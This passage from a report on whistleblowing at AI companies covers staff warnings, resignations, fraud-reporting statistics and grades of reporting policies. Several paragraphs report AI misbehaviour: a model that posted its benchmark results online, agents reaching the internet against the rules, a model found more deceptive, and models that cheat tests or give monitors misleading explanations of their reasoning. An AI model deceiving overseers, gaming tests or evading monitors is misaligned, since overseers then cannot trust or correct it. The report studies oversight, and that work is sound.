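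The timing makes it hard to credit the employees' warnings for these changes. The engineers moved within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, and the new rewards followed a journalist's questions. Staff may have helped by explaining what needed fixing, but public embarrassment seems to have done more to make it a priority.

### Warnings at other companies

A superior can also change a warning before passing it on. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees had assessed Bard, the company's first public chatbot, and concluded that it was not ready because it could cause harm. Jen Gennai, who led the AI governance group, changed their assessment before it went to senior leaders, who approved the launch. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. The leaders could have judged her changes for themselves if they had received both versions.

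Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to stop supplying AI to military organisations. They asked leaders to investigate existing contracts and create a body to prevent military use in future. Time magazine reported in August that the company had done neither, according to four employees. Google said that it followed its published AI principles and that the contract at issue was not for military work.

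An earlier protest at Google had succeeded, at least for a while. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The 2018 campaign had many more signatures than the later one, and Google could meet its employees' main demand by giving up one contract.

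Meta's clearest case comes from its messaging service WhatsApp, not its AI research. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, alleged in a lawsuit in September 2025 that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could have copied it unnoticed. He said he had warned several executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, and that managers retaliated. Meta replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. If Baig was right about the access, Meta had a weakness that would also make insider theft hard to detect in an AI laboratory.

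The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety staff at X, the social network that merged with xAI, had repeatedly warned managers that AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. By then, users had made very large numbers of sexualised images with Grok. Elon Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok. X then restricted the editing of pictures of real people after governments in several countries objected.

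### When a company acted on a concern

Concerns about a model sometimes lead a company to stop using it. Transformer reports that OpenAI recorded misbehaviour by the unreleased OpenAI model that posted its benchmark results online, and withdrew it from internal use until researchers could control it better, although no law required this. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon saw the decision as a good sign, because staff liked the model and losing it slowed their work. OpenAI later put the model back into use with stronger safeguards.

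OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was introducing new safety practices because Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. These decisions were expensive and show that the company's leaders sometimes accept bad news from their own staff.

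Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a report in which Anthropic said it had decided not to release an internal model it calls "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models. In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether the change in the estimate began with a worried employee or a routine review.

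Almost all these concerns were about a model, and several came from formal tests. A test result is easier for an executive to accept than an accusation, because the executive has already approved the process that produced it. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how these companies treat an employee who reports a senior colleague.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Staff had already left OpenAI and Anthropic over concerns about AI, including in February 2026 (Axios, 2026), but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted far more attention. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

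Coxon left after four months, giving up shares that would have begun to vest two months later. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what would happen as the pressure grew. His warning was a prediction, which an internal investigation could not have confirmed or refuted.

In an unusual reaction from inside Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. It is a good sign for the company's culture that a senior employee could contradict its public image, but his agreement with Coxon does not mean the company has changed course.

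In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic in early October, he argued that OpenAI was not careful enough and that its practice of releasing a system, finding problems and then strengthening safeguards made periodic failures inevitable. He wanted AI developers to plan more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. Guards at the Y-12 uranium site ignored alarms, which shows that such layers also need people who respond to them.

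NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports OpenAI's reply that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier supports this, while the Hugging Face incident supports Robinson. He acknowledged using a public relations firm but said that speaking out was his own decision. The firm may have helped the essay reach more readers, but its involvement does not affect whether he was right.

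Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Like Aschenbrenner's dismissal, these could be ordinary enforcement or punishment of critics, and colleagues who cannot tell which may become less willing to raise concerns. An outside director could review any dismissal of safety staff for mishandling information and tell employees whether the evidence supported it.

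On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main worries: that training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give monitors misleading explanations. Some employees thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

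The report drew on more than two dozen people. That is a large number for this kind of investigation, but the companies have thousands of employees, so the report cannot show what share of them agrees. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down even at a cost. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios gave no response from executives to that specific allegation.

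### Why the published cases can mislead

Journalists are much more likely to hear about a warning that a company ignored than about one that it heeded. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to call a reporter. Suppose staff raise 100 serious warnings and the company acts on 80 of them. If half of the ignored warnings reach the press, but only one in 40 of the others:

```
ignored warnings that become public:  20 x 50%   = 10
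heeded warnings that become public:   80 x 2.5%  = 2
ignored share of the public cases:    10 / 12    = 83%
```

The company heeds four in five warnings, but a reader would conclude that it ignores most of them. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could be much worse. Ten ignored warnings also stay secret in the example, and agreements like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 would keep more of them secret. The press can therefore exaggerate the share of warnings that a company ignores while underestimating how many it ignores.

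The alert of 27 June looks decisive in hindsight, but the on-call staff had to judge it among other alerts. A fairer test is whether the recipient made a reasonable decision with the information available, given the effort and delay needed to find out more. OpenAI fails this test at least in part, because agents had already reached the internet against its rules and it could have paused one evaluation for a few days. Its leaders' response to Aschenbrenner is harder to judge. He had a plausible argument but no known Chinese theft to point to, and stronger protection against China would have slowed the whole company for years.

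Anonymous accounts usually give one side of a dispute, and several articles may rely on the same few people. The company often cannot answer in detail without revealing security measures or personnel records. Sworn testimony, contracts and a company's own admissions deserve more weight. The failures best supported by such evidence are the exit agreements and the missed signals before the Hugging Face incident.

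A company that believes it is treated unfairly could keep a register of serious warnings, with the date, the recipient, the decision and the reasons for it. An outside auditor could examine a random sample, including warnings that managers resolved quietly or rejected for good reasons. The auditor would also need to ask employees directly whether they had raised warnings missing from the register, since a manager who suppresses a warning is unlikely to record it.

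## Surveys and statistics on internal reporting

Fraud investigators and reporting-hotline providers have collected figures on internal reports for decades. Their data covers thousands of organisations, including many whose employees never spoke to a journalist. Most of it concerns stolen money, but it gives some idea of how often people speak up, whom they tell and what happens to them afterwards.

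### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, regularly surveys its members about fraud cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they helped to expose about a quarter of all the frauds.

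Automated data monitoring and surveillance together found only about 5% of the frauds. The frauds they caught had typically lasted six or seven months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by a tip. These shares may not apply to the theft of model weights, because a transfer of several terabytes should be easier to detect automatically than a false invoice, which can look like a real one.

Many whistleblowers told a person instead of using a formal channel, and 32% went first to their direct supervisor. The outcome then depends on what the supervisor does, as it did in Jack Teixeira's unit. Organisations with a formal reporting channel discovered frauds after a median of 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that set one up probably have better controls in general.

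The figures also show a difference by rank:

| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median time before discovery | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

Executives control more money, which could explain the larger losses but not why their frauds lasted almost three times as long as those of ordinary employees. Executives may be better at hiding fraud, or their staff may be slower to report them. Either explanation would be consistent with the accountability gap, though ACFE does not separate the two.

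ACFE's members choose which cases to submit, and they can submit only frauds that have been discovered. The 43% is therefore a share of known frauds, and tips must expose a smaller share of all frauds.

### What happens to employees who expose fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. This is lower than the share in ACFE's data, probably because the paper covers large public scandals, while ACFE's data includes many small thefts that companies dealt with privately.

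Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This was a small group, and it excludes anyone who stayed anonymous or whose manager fixed the problem quietly. The figure is better evidence of what happens to people who publicly expose a major fraud than of the risk in making an ordinary internal report.

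Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. US law gives a person who exposes fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, which matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. Neither California's SB 53 nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers a similar reward.

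*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The economists based this estimate on former clients of Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that collapsed in 2002. After the collapse, these companies came under unusual scrutiny, which revealed frauds that might otherwise have escaped notice.

### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

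*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of internal reporting, analyses nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the supplier Anthropic uses for anonymous reports. Welch explained in Security Magazine that NAVEX had given the two professors limited access to anonymised reports made between 2004 and 2017.

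Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes a study that compared how actively each company's staff used the internal reporting system with the company's later legal troubles. The study measured activity by the number of reports, how many employees took part and how much information they gave.

According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits and paid smaller amounts. A company whose use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

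Internal reports may reduce lawsuits because managers who learn of a problem early can fix it before it reaches a court. But good management could also produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. This is plausible because the professors also found that companies with weak governance, weak controls or rapid growth used their reporting systems less, according to a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*. Frontier developers are growing rapidly, so a low number of reports at one of them deserves more suspicion than it would at a stable company.

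In an article hosted by NAVEX Global (2018), professors Stubben and Welch say compliance officers told them that many leadership teams aimed to receive no reports at all. They point out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling staff that the reporting system exists. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. NAVEX sells hotlines and benefits from this argument, but Stubben and Welch's main study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

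A reporting channel can also do harm if nothing is done about the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which a channel could make matters worse when the punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. A laboratory game leaves out careers and friendships, but it let the experimenters control the punishment, which researchers can seldom do in a real company.

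### What colleagues notice before a theft

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (2019), a study by the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, found that people had noticed worrying behaviour in almost 40% of cases ending in conviction. RAND cites this figure.

Other studies give much higher figures. ACFE's members recalled at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of fraudsters, and the figure was 97% in the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite. The studies covered different crimes and defined warning signs differently.

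None of these figures shows how often innocent people behave in the same way, and without that number an overseer cannot tell what a warning sign is worth. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, one of them is a thief, and colleagues have a 40% chance of noticing something worrying about the thief:

| Innocent employees who show similar behaviour | Chance that an employee who worries colleagues is the thief |
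|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 4% | About 1 in 300 |
| 0.4% | About 1 in 30 |

In the first row, the behaviour is as common among innocent staff as among thieves, so the company learns nothing by noticing it. Signs such as stress, debt or resentment of a manager may be closer to the first row, while repeated attempts to open files unrelated to a person's job may be closer to the last. Researchers could estimate the missing rate among innocent staff by asking the same questions about randomly chosen employees in similar jobs who had committed no offence.

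The Defense Department figure also measures what people noticed, whether or not they reported it. Even if colleagues had reported everything they noticed, they would have given no warning in more than 60% of these cases.

### Surveys of people who work on AI

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. This is the most striking figure about AI companies, but also among the weakest. More than half said they had stayed quiet more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares.

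The question covered concerns about a model's accuracy or capabilities as well as its safety, so an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated product demonstration would count the same as one who kept quiet about a stolen model. Some of those who kept quiet in the meeting may have told their manager afterwards. There is no public register of AI workers from which to draw a random sample, so such surveys depend on who agrees to answer, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer.

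A broader survey gives a lower figure. *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) reports a poll of more than 1,000 Americans commissioned by the law firm Outten & Golden. In the poll, 22% said they had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work, and a third said they would not report misconduct for fear of the consequences. The second figure is based on what people expected to do, which may differ from what they would do. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject.

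The whistleblower support group AIWI has interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One employee was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and these would be much harder to prove in court.

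AIWI has also published the stories of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones from AI and other technology companies. These accounts help explain why people hesitate to report concerns, but they cannot be used to estimate how many hesitate, because people who contact a whistleblower group are more likely than their colleagues to have had a bad experience.

AIWI's anonymous survey with Coventry University could provide better evidence. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up, the available channels and how companies evaluate concerns. To exclude impostors, AIWI controls how it recruits respondents, asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer and removes inconsistent responses. AIWI had not published any results by early December 2026.

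AIWI does not plan to compare companies, and respondents do not have to name their employer. This should make employees more willing to answer, but the results may not reveal which company has a problem. Employees who distrust their employer most might be especially eager to take part, or too worried to open the survey.

Employees who answer a survey may still hold back concerns. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) describes a study at a global consulting firm where staff filled in a short survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, a person rated a subject favourably and later raised a substantial concern about it. That is only about nine to 18 people at one firm, and a person can be satisfied overall and still have a concern. Still, the result is a reason to follow up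 a good survey score with conversations.

### Grades for whistleblowing policies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades nine AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts assessed evidence collected up to 3 June. Whistleblowing accounts for three of the four topics under "governance and accountability" but has no letter grade of its own. The reviewers decide how much weight to give each topic.

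Anthropic received a B in this category, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. On a separate scale for the content of whistleblowing policies, five of the nine companies scored zero for provisions specific to AI safety, such as protection for staff who report a breach of the company's safety framework.

Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for suppressing dissent in practice. It had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about working there. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

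The grades reflect expert judgement of public documents, press reports and answers that only five of the nine companies supplied. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so the two organisations' findings are not fully independent. AIWI says its own, narrower company ratings measure only how open a company is about its policy.

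The institute found no public record of whistleblowers or retaliation at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, yet all three failed. A company could have no such record whether its staff are contented or frightened.

### What would show that a channel works

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many employees see a problem and how many of those report it. Two companies of equal size can therefore receive the same number for opposite reasons:

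```
Company A:  200 employees see a problem x 10% report it = 20 reports
Company B:   25 employees see a problem x 80% report it = 20 reports
```

Company A has eight times as many employees who saw a problem, and 180 of them kept quiet. If it won its employees' trust and 80% reported what they saw, it would receive 160 reports, and an outsider might conclude its conduct had become much worse. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) warns against this conclusion.

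An anonymous survey can separate the two explanations by asking employees whether they saw a serious problem in the past year and, if so, whether they reported it. Companies in some other industries already publish statistics on the outcomes of reports. Each common measure can mislead by itself, but a second figure makes it easier to interpret:

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to publish with it |
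|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | A rise may come from more wrongdoing or more trust | The share of employees who saw a problem and reported it |
| Time to answer | Investigators can close a case quickly by doing little | The share of closed cases that an outside auditor found inadequate |
| Share of reports upheld | A high share may mean that staff speak up only when they have proof | The share closed for lack of evidence, separately from those disproved |
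| Retaliation claims | Having none may mean that nobody dares to complain | Pay, promotions and departures among people who reported, compared with similar colleagues |

Comparing careers would be especially useful because it could reveal the subtle consequences that AIWI's interviewee expected. Someone outside management would have to make the comparison, since a manager could use a list of anonymous reporters to punish them.

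The Future of Life Institute proposes another benchmark, which requires at least 70% of staff to agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. A company of 3,000 people could meet the survey threshold even if 900 disagreed. If those 900 included most of the security team, the channel would fail where the company needs it most. The company should therefore publish separate results for sensitive teams that are large enough to protect individuals. It could also ask whether staff would feel safe reporting an executive, since their answers may be very different from those about raising concerns in general.

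Developers also need to publish separate figures for reports about senior people, including how long the investigations took and how many reports were upheld. A developer may receive only one or two such reports a year, too few to publish figures without identifying someone. It could combine the figures for several years, or let an outside auditor compare how it handled those cases with how it handled the rest and publish the conclusion.
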